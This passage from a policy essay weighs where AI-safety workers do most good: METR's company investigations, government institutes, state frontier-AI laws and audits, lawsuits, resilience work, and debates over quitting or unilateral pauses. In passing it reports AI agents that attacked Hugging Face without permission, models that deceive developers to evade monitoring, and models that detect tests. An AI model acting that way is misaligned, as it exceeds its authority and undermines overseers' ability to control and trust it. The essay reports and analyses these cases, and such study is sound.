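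These people had some of the advantages of working at a company, such as access to its information and systems, and could also publish what they found. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the Hugging Face attack to the US Senate five weeks after the report came out. By contrast, Korbak reports losing a job at OpenAI over conversations with METR.

But METR had no authority over what the companies did next. Its May report described the danger of agents acting without permission, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later. Access helped METR understand the problem and tell lawmakers about it, but fixing it was still up to the companies.

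### Depending on the companies

A company may refuse future access to an evaluator that upsets it. Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

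This is an uncomfortable admission, and they deserve credit for publishing it. It doesn't mean the findings are wrong, but readers can't know which sentences would have been harsher if METR had a right of access to OpenAI. American air-crash investigators can legally compel an airline or manufacturer to provide evidence, so they don't have to worry that criticism will cost them access to the next investigation.

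Money seems to be a smaller problem than access. METR took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for the two investigations, though it accepted free use of their models. At OpenAI this was worth roughly $400,000, which is a lot for six days but less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026. Losing a company's free credits would matter much less than losing access to its internal models and staff, which would end this kind of work there.

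According to its website, METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with the UK institute, and advises the EU AI Office. People also move between these organisations. Joe Benton went from Anthropic to METR, and Jasmine Wang went from the UK institute to OpenAI. Someone who has worked on a company's systems knows where to look for problems, but may also have friends there or hope to go back.

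Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations. METR's record is also somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic gave it more access after it said publicly in May that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research was inadequate. But that is one company's response, and a company with more to hide might have responded differently. In September 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside evaluators or auditors. The pledge makes it more awkward for a company to refuse all evaluators, but the company may still be able to choose the one it likes best.

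Government staff are less exposed to this problem in one way, because a company that shuts out a government's testers risks annoying the government. But they depend on politicians. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and a few months later the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American counterpart. A president can also cancel the executive order behind the American testing regime. Irving writes that the room for useful government action seemed to shrink for a while after he joined, and then "expanded enormously", so people who joined during the bad period needed patience.

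Despite people's worry that government work is slow, Irving found the institute less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he arrived, partly because it was small. The institute became a bit more bureaucratic as it grew, though he says the staff kept working to streamline it. Successful projects also persuaded people in government to give it more freedom.

### Who can get these jobs

Citizenship rules limit which of the three public bodies many people can apply to. US federal jobs generally go to American citizens, and EU institutions normally hire citizens of member states. The British civil service is open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, along with some Europeans, though the UK institute has encouraged people who don't meet the usual rules to apply. Sensitive work also requires security vetting, which can be difficult for recent immigrants. An evaluator such as METR can hire more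 freely, but its staff still need permission to work where they live.

The pay puts other people off. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. That is a good salary in Britain, but an experienced researcher could earn several times as much at a frontier company. The difference may matter more to someone with a family in London or large student debts than to someone who has already spent a few years on an OpenAI salary.

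There aren't many jobs either. If the 135 government positions in the 2025 headcount grew by a quarter in a year, roughly as fast as the whole field had been growing, and a tenth of the staff left, about 47 jobs would open worldwide. The true number could easily be twice as high, since the bodies themselves report more staff, but some of those openings would be for lawyers or economists. Irving isn't sure how many countries need their own institute. He advises the smaller institutes to do some research to build up expertise, but not to evaluate every risk as the British one tries to.

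Evaluators don't need huge teams. The Anthropic assessment took several people about 27 person-weeks in total. Running a similar assessment year-round at each of five companies would take about 13 people. METR does much more than this and has the money to grow. If each employee cost $700,000 a year, including computing, $71 million would pay for about 100 people for one year or 34 for three. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and laws that require independent audits may create more of these jobs. Even so, this route can employ hundreds of people in the next few years, but probably not thousands.

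The shortage is worse among experienced people. Irving says the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior staff than senior researchers, and that the juniors sometimes lack the advice senior colleagues could give. So a recent graduate who joins may be fairly replaceable, even if the job is excellent training. A senior company researcher who moves there is more likely to do work that nobody else would have done. In his 2024 essay about joining, Irving said that senior people doing technical work close to policy were in especially short supply. All but one of the many people he asked thought he should take the job.

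## Law, universities and public pressure

From 2028, every large frontier AI company operating in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor each year and show it unredacted safety documents. By contrast, METR could examine OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside only because the companies agreed. A state senator, a non-profit and the state's emergency management agency helped shape the Illinois rule without needing to work at an AI company.

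This is a counterexample to the premise that only company staff and monitors can change the companies' decisions, but a modest one, because Anthropic helped shape the rule and nobody has done an audit yet.

### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three require the biggest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. The full duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. "Catastrophic" means killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of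 damage, in a single incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protects whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Requires an annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois law also covers models that a company keeps for its own use, which the EU's AI Act mostly doesn't. Companies must send the state a summary of their risk assessments for these models, normally every three months.

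The law has some large gaps. A developer that learned to build an equally capable model with less computing power would fall outside it. The definition of an incident is also narrow. If nobody is hurt and there is no catastrophic damage, a company has to report an incident only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a hacking test.

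Fines under the law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. At the rate of its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If the law changes what companies do, it will probably be because they don't want a public finding that they broke their own rules.

### How Illinois got its audits

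New York's bill once had a similar audit requirement. Negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with text almost identical to California's (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Legislative leaders then won some concessions (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025).

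In Illinois, OpenAI first backed a very different bill, SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the bill would have shielded frontier developers that met some basic transparency requirements from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, even if their model had helped someone make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Within a month, OpenAI appeared to be backtracking in written testimony to the state senate, according to a Transformer report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

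Meanwhile, Illinois senators held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills and negotiated privately with the companies. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in the state capital. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a stricter bill that also required companies to protect children who use chatbots, and Anthropic supported the House version. Edly-Allen switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations, and both companies endorsed it.

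The audit requirement was the most disputed part. Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Seeing this problem took no technical knowledge, and the final law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence. According to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026), the amendments drew on requests from the emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law creates no new civil liability. Several technology trade groups still opposed the bill, but the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the governor signed it in July.

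Outsiders therefore won something that much of the industry fought. But two of the leading companies supported them and also got things they wanted, so the Illinois case doesn't show that outsiders can pass a rule that every frontier company opposes.

OpenAI may have changed its position for several reasons. Critics had embarrassed it, some of its employees say they pushed for the change, and Anthropic was winning credit for opposing the liability shield. OpenAI also wanted states to pass matching laws that could serve as a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

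The Illinois law, SB 315, may already have affected the debate in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte had been offering transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. After SB 315 passed, Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that any federal deal would now have to include audits. In July, Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, introduced a bill with independent audits and a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and Obernolte may have changed his mind for other reasons.

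### Who will do the audits

An auditor in Illinois must check whether a company follows its own framework and the law's other safety rules, which takes several kinds of skill. Engineers can check whether the company ran the tests and secured its model weights as promised. People who have audited banks or hospitals can examine internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have any real power. Lawyers can judge whether the company made a misleading statement about risk, which the law forbids unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

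Audits will probably create few jobs at first. If ten companies qualified and each audit took 12 people three months, the work would amount to 30 full-time jobs. If each of those jobs led to three more at law firms, the state agency and the companies' compliance departments, the total would be 120. These numbers are guesses, but 120 is nearly the number of people in government safety work in the 2025 headcount.

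The people who write auditing standards may matter more than those who carry out the first audits. No profession of certified frontier AI auditors exists yet. The trade groups took this as a reason to wait, while the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the law to create one. Someone at a university or an accounting firm could write a good auditing standard and so affect every company it applied to.

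The auditors will have better access than METR had in one respect, because companies must show them all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But a company can require them to read documents on its premises and can limit their note-taking. It also chooses and pays its auditor, and the audit rules don't stop it from replacing a strict one the next year. The audit compares a company with its own promises, and vague promises are easy to keep. The NYU centre gives the example of "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company keeps whether or not it consults outside experts.

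### The case for staying in a university

Lawmakers who want to close gaps like these need advice from people who understand AI and don't work for the companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas worry that such people are becoming scarce. They have watched friends and colleagues leave prestigious academic posts, and say AI expertise is gathering in what they call the "Silicon Tower". As professors and students leave for the companies, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

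A legislature that hears only from companies' lobbyists can't easily tell a technical obstacle from a commercial preference. Academics can therefore help it even if their safety research is no better than that of company staff. In the earlier formula, each departure also raises *c* for the experts who remain, because fewer people could give the same advice.

The obvious objection is that academics don't know what the newest models can do. Chandar and Frazier accept that company researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that safety research has been moving from universities to the companies and to non-profits that have more money and can work faster. A professor who last looked closely at the technology two years ago could give confident but badly outdated advice.

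How much limited access matters depends on the question. An adviser on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs recent test results, and should probably come from a government institute or an evaluator. But Bullock could identify the liability shield's weaknesses from the text of the bill, without access to an unreleased model. Working out who should be allowed to audit a company doesn't require that access either. Courts can also partly solve the access problem. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and an expert witness may be allowed to read confidential material that the company would not have volunteered.

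Universities can't match AI companies' salaries. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that they shouldn't try, and should instead attract people by staying committed to the public interest. But academics aren't automatically independent of AI companies, since the companies fund some university research and many professors hope their students will get jobs there.

### Attention and changed decisions

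Showing that a campaign got attention is much easier than showing that it changed a decision. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that searches for "AI resilience" in Britain rose by 4,500% in a year. That increase does not show whether any minister or chief executive did anything differently.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. In a study published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would hear from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. Being contacted made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Contact from constituents may have a different effect on AI bills, because companies also spend heavily to influence legislators. Extra votes also wouldn't have mattered much to SB 315, which passed the Senate by a wide margin. The main dispute was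 over the bill's contents, and much of it took place in private.

OpenAI's retreat from the liability shield is probably the best-documented case of criticism affecting a frontier company's policy. After the criticism, the company stopped supporting a legal protection that could have been worth billions of dollars after a disaster. But nobody can know whether it would have done so without the outrage in April 2026. The decision was also about lobbying, and it didn't require OpenAI to change how it trained or released any model.

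Companies and their leaders can apply public pressure too. Fox News reported that Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, said leading figures in the AI industry had funded a $100 million advertising campaign against him. Bores also blamed industry pressure for Hochul's rewrite of the bill. Other legislators can see from his case that sponsoring such a bill may draw this kind of opposition.

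Public pressure may matter more after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats who want to regulate AI won back control of Congress. So far, campaigners have had more visible effect on what companies say about laws than on what those companies build.

### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the complaint relies on examples of cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity.

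The non-profits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The day after the filing, no company had responded and no court had ruled.

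The case looks difficult. No American law bans superintelligence, so the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that older laws already cover it. Private plaintiffs under this statute must also show they have lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm they fear hasn't happened. And judges may be reluctant to halt a whole industry while Congress is considering how to regulate it.

A case that survives early attempts to dismiss it could force the companies to hand over internal documents, even if it eventually fails. It could also do some harm, because the plaintiffs are quoting executives' warnings against them, and other executives may decide it is safer to say less about the dangers. If the plaintiffs won an order against even one model, outsiders would have stopped a frontier company from building something, which no safety team is known to have done.

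### Protecting everyone else

All of these approaches try to change the companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that people worried about AI should put much more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence.

Their argument starts from the expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available, so society can't rely on every developer to make its models safe or every user to behave well. They also expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. In their view, many company executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly treat capability as the only thing that matters. They think the executives, who want to race ahead, and the critics, who want to stop,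 both pay too little attention to hospitals, courts and workplaces.

If they are right, many people can contribute to AI safety without changing employer. A hospital's IT manager can install security updates within a day instead of a month. A water engineer can make sure staff know how to run the pumps by hand if the software fails. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks, so such work is becoming more urgent.

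In the formula, such a person has a very high *a*, because they don't need an AI company's permission to use their own work. But *v* is small if that work protects only one town. Someone who designs a procedure that thousands of water companies adopt has much more leverage, though most water engineers will never get the chance to design one.

Resilience may be less neglected than it was. According to Woollaston, the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That sum would fund the whole AI safety field for about 36 years, if 1,400 people work in it and each costs $500,000 a year. But when the foundation first announced a $25 billion commitment in October 2025, the money was also for medical research. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team is another reason to wait and see how much the foundation spends. Governments and businesses also spent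 heavily on cybersecurity and public health long before modern AI, so the neglected part is probably preparation for what AI will change.

A more serious objection is that there may not be enough time to build resilience. Parekh quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Large organisations often take years to replace important computer systems. Resilience might also do little against AI systems that can find new weaknesses faster than people fix the old ones.

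Kapoor and colleagues doubt that things will move so fast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under its control. In their newer essay, Kapoor and colleagues cite a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by AI agents. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved very quickly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. But agents could improve a great deal within a year, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic gives some reason to expect it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly, which should help settle the question.

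The same objection applies to legislation, since the first Illinois audits will take place in 2028, after the date Coxon gave. Short forecasts are therefore a reason to prefer measures that work within weeks, such as getting security fixes to users faster. Faster fixes would leave less time for attacks like those in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

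## Whether safety-minded people should stay out of the companies

People who worry about AI can do useful work at a government institute, an evaluator or a state legislature, so they don't have to join a frontier company to contribute. A company job is worth taking only if it does more good than harm, which is the last premise in the argument for proximity.

Critics of taking safety jobs at frontier AI companies make four main objections. Safety work may speed up AI development, and it may make a company look safer than it is. Pay and colleagues may change a person's judgement. And people who leave may find that legal agreements stop them from speaking, or that other employers don't trust them.

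80,000 Hours answers most of these objections in its guide to company jobs, but it has some ties to the companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this. Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, before joining Anthropic in November 2025.

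### Speeding up development

Alignment research can make a product better. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers they rate highly. Most researchers consider this an alignment technique because it helps developers control what a model does. But a model that does what people want is also more useful, so it attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the next model.

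80,000 Hours accepts that this technique arguably sped up the whole field. It still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, though it says people disagree strongly about which research has done so. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of the main effects is bringing transformative AI closer.

Part of its advice on applying that rule is out of date. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models sped up progress most, and that work after the main training, such as fine-tuning, did less. A month later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning after the main training. Someone who chose post-training work in 2024 to avoid speeding up AI may have ended up in one of the fastest-moving parts of the field.

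80,000 Hours also suggests that slower progress could sometimes be more dangerous. If computing power keeps growing while research stalls, the next breakthrough could make models much more capable all at once, leaving society less time to adapt. This is called a hardware overhang. The argument depends on companies buying chips at much the same rate however good their models are. Anthropic's computing commitments suggest they don't, because a company spends that much only if it expects its models to sell.

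To weigh the objection with invented numbers, suppose an extra month of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A safety project that brings powerful AI forward by three days then adds about 0.1 points of risk, so it reduces risk overall only if it removes more than that in some other way. A reliable method for catching deceptive models might easily do so, but a method that mostly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use probably wouldn't.

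### Making a company look safe

A company with respected safety researchers may find it easier to win over regulators, customers and recruits, even if its executives ignore the researchers' advice. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. He says Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI by talking publicly about alignment, much as OpenAI once did with its non-profit structure, but that the two companies' lobbyists tell governments much the same things.

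Outsiders can't easily check what lobbyists say in private. In Illinois, at least, Anthropic opposed the liability shield that OpenAI first supported. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is a better-documented example of the problem. After the team's leaders resigned, 80,000 Hours concluded that OpenAI was investing less than many people had thought and than some of its public statements implied.

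80,000 Hours doesn't really rebut this objection, but it does tell job applicants how to avoid being fooled. It advises them to look at what a company spends and which deals it signs, and to remember that its staff are there partly because they believe in its decisions. This is sensible advice for applicants, but it does little for a legislator who is reassured by a famous researcher's name on a company's website.

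A better reply is that safety staff can also make their employer look worse. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). An outsider who said the same thing would have been much easier to dismiss. Some readers may have trusted Anthropic more because its staff could say this, but they also learned something true about the company.

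### Pay and colleagues

Companies often pay staff partly in shares, which staff receive only if they stay for a set time. 80,000 Hours says these "golden handcuffs" make it hard for some people to leave as soon as they think they should. It also reports that some people it consulted warned against these jobs because colleagues can change a person's mind for bad reasons.

It responds that a new employee probably won't reverse their views completely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat worried about the risks, and that colleagues can also change someone's mind with good arguments. It recommends keeping savings, friends and intellectual influences outside the company, and being ready to quit. It also says these jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, but few people know how sensitive they are until someone offers them a lot of money.

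Staff may also keep believing that AI is dangerous but get used to building it. In a passage from *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. Asking employees how dangerous they think AI is wouldn't detect this change. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

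Bengio's experience shows that people outside the companies can deceive themselves too. He admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he loved his research and didn't want to believe it could do harm. He was a university professor, so company shares can't explain his self-deception.

Carlsmith is a test case because outsiders can compare what he writes at Anthropic with the long studies of power-seeking and scheming AI he published before joining. Four months after he started, he published a long essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), in which he speaks only for himself. He treats "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it, as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress on safety techniques and good evaluation of risks.

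Working at Anthropic didn't stop Carlsmith from publicly taking the idea of a slowdown seriously. But he joined with an established reputation and a record to be consistent with, which a 23-year-old starting their first serious job there doesn't have.

### Being able to speak after leaving

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Former staff who broke the agreements risked losing their shares, and they couldn't reveal that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped the practice after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours warns that a company could still find ways to pressure people who leave.

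Anthropic used such terms too, though less widely. According to a company statement in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, another series of posts on LessWrong, Anthropic included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company said it was removing them, that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that it would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns. It added that nobody had ever risked losing vested shares for criticising the company.

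Even without these terms, former staff still have to keep confidential information secret. There are also milder constraints. Before publishing his post about changing jobs, Carlsmith showed it to the communications staff of both his old and new employers. He disclosed this and said he spoke only for himself, but readers can't tell whether he would have written anything differently otherwise.

Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone from a frontier company, especially if that person still owns its shares. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring for experienced staff, since METR hired Benton and the UK AI Security Institute hired Irving. But these examples include only people who were hired, and applicants rejected because of their past employers seldom say so publicly.

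### The departures of autumn 2026

Coxon worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, where he stayed for only four months. On 9 September he announced his resignation on X, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He therefore had no financial stake in Anthropic's success, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, its main rival.

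Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that it might in future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners and may skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that people at Anthropic were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pushing ahead. Meanwhile, the models were becoming harder to check, since they now often detect when someone is testing them.

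Four months isn't long enough to learn everything about a company, and a prediction about its incentives is weaker evidence than a documented failure. But people with longer experience supported Coxon's warning. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

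Two days after Coxon's announcement, Benton explained the decision to leave Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. Benton thinks it might be enough to hold AI progress at its current pace, and is optimistic that people can build the technical tools to do so. Political will is missing, and so is legal protection for companies, which could break competition law by agreeing to hold back together.

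Benton doubts that the political will can emerge while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. In Carlsmith's terms, outsiders must be able to evaluate the risk before they will support restraint. Benton therefore wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and submit to independent assessments against minimum standards.

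This is an argument against relying on company staff, but not against working closely with the companies. Benton went to an evaluator that works inside them, and brought years of closer contact with the subject than most outsiders have. Benton did not single out Anthropic as worse than its rivals, and wrote that it had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but partly through luck.

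Bengio went further in October and told researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all "access to vastly more information and resources" than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, that no company or country is ready to build AI safely, and that sufficient regulation won't arrive in time.

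Bengio also offers them work at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He says it needs more people. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to this work in the month of his appeal. That is about 0.02% of Anthropic's computing commitments, so LawZero can't match the companies' largest models unless Bengio raises the billions he is seeking. It may not need to, if a smaller model can demonstrate a safer design that others copy.

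### The case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the campaign to get people to stop unilaterally has become counterproductive. In his essay "Against SURA", he coined the term SURA for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously should stop even if their rivals will race on. Employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities, and even if their company is better than the others. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for anyone else.

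Alexander would most like governments and companies to agree on a pause, which he calls Plan A. If they don't, Plan C is mainly for the more careful companies to reach dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. As Mowshowitz summarises the essay, Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so the world should prepare for Plan C while it campaigns for Plan A. Plan C needs people inside the companies who care about alignment, so a campaign that persuades them to leave would damage it.

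A small calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that things go well 90% of the time if there is a global pause. The other numbers are invented too:

| Assumption about alignment | Strategy | Chance of a pause | Chance things go well without one | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly hopeful | Stay and prepare | 10% | 50% | 54% |
| Fairly hopeful | SURA | 20% | 45% | 54% |
| Pessimistic | Stay and prepare | 10% | 10% | 18% |
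| Pessimistic | SURA | 20% | 9% | 25% |

In both cases, SURA doubles the chance of a pause and makes Plan C a tenth less likely to work. These effects cancel out for someone fairly hopeful about alignment, but SURA is clearly better for a pessimist, who gives Plan C little chance of working anyway.

Alexander and Mowshowitz also disagree about the effects. Alexander thinks SURA would make even a pause less likely. Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for Plan A to fail, and calls this Alexander's best point, but expects a reasonable amount of quitting and warning to help Plan C as well. He doesn't claim to be sure, and says that extreme versions could do harm and that the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

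The disagreements would look even smaller if the participants treated these questions separately. An employee deciding whether to resign doesn't decide whether the company pauses, and someone can think a company should continue development without thinking that its lead makes the world safer.

### Whether one person should quit

A company with 1,000 researchers can lose one without falling noticeably behind, so Alexander's worry about the careful companies losing their lead is a poor reason for any particular person to stay.

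His worry makes more sense about a public appeal to leave, because such an appeal mostly persuades the most concerned employees. If they all go, only less worried colleagues remain, and nobody does the unglamorous safety work, needing few resources, that Shlegeris imagined for ten employees in an indifferent company. Irving's advice that many safety researchers, but not all, should move to governments avoids this problem.

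The answer should also depend on the job. Someone who makes models more capable mainly helps the company move faster, so they need to believe that speeding up this particular company is good. Mowshowitz puts the burden of proof on them, saying they need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. A safety researcher can stay for a much more ordinary reason, such as maintaining a monitor that nobody else understands. They still have to ask who would take over the work, and whether a job like Benton's would be more useful.

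It is therefore possible to reject SURA, which tells all these people to leave, and still think that a large number of them should.

### Whether a company should pause alone

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a pause. In Irving's plan, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If its rivals don't pause too, it starts training again.

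A company that did this would lose some of its lead but stay in the race. It would also keep the safety-minded staff that Plan C needs. It could begin at once, because it would define the pause to suit its own teams rather than negotiate a definition with everyone else. Other companies and governments could help tighten the terms later.

Irving doesn't think it would be easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do, because the company would then have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, or would stop in response. Companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence. Part of Irving's own plan has the same difficulty, since a paused company also has to decide, while losing money, when its rivals have failed to follow.

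The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants something similar on a national scale. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an international slowdown is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate one. If China still seems determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

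Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects this. In an essay that Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first and believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Yet the training delay he announced in the same essay, though far less than Irving asked for, shows that a company can slow part of its work without first getting its rivals to agree.

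### Whether a safer company's lead is worth having

Safety takes time and money, and a company that is ahead has more of both to spare. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, sides with Alexander for this reason. If the leading companies paused, the ones behind would catch up, and all of them would then take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason than Coxon or Bengio to want a pause now. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

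CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer, describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 gives several arguments for this strategy, including that commercial success helps a company influence policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But the lead is only useful if it is long enough, and CA23 expects it to be less than a month when Anthropic needs it.

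A month might be worth more than it sounds. In Todd's shortest scenario, AI systems help the companies make five years of progress in one year, so a month would hold about five months of research at today's pace. This assumes that AI speeds up alignment research as much as everything else. It may not, because AI agents have improved fastest on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether an alignment method works.

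Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the idea itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He says that Plan C amounts to "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate before the bad guys catch up, and that nationalists in the technology industry make much the same argument less thoughtfully. He appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's own essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Every company and country can persuade itself that it is the careful one, and if they all follow Plan C, the result is a race.

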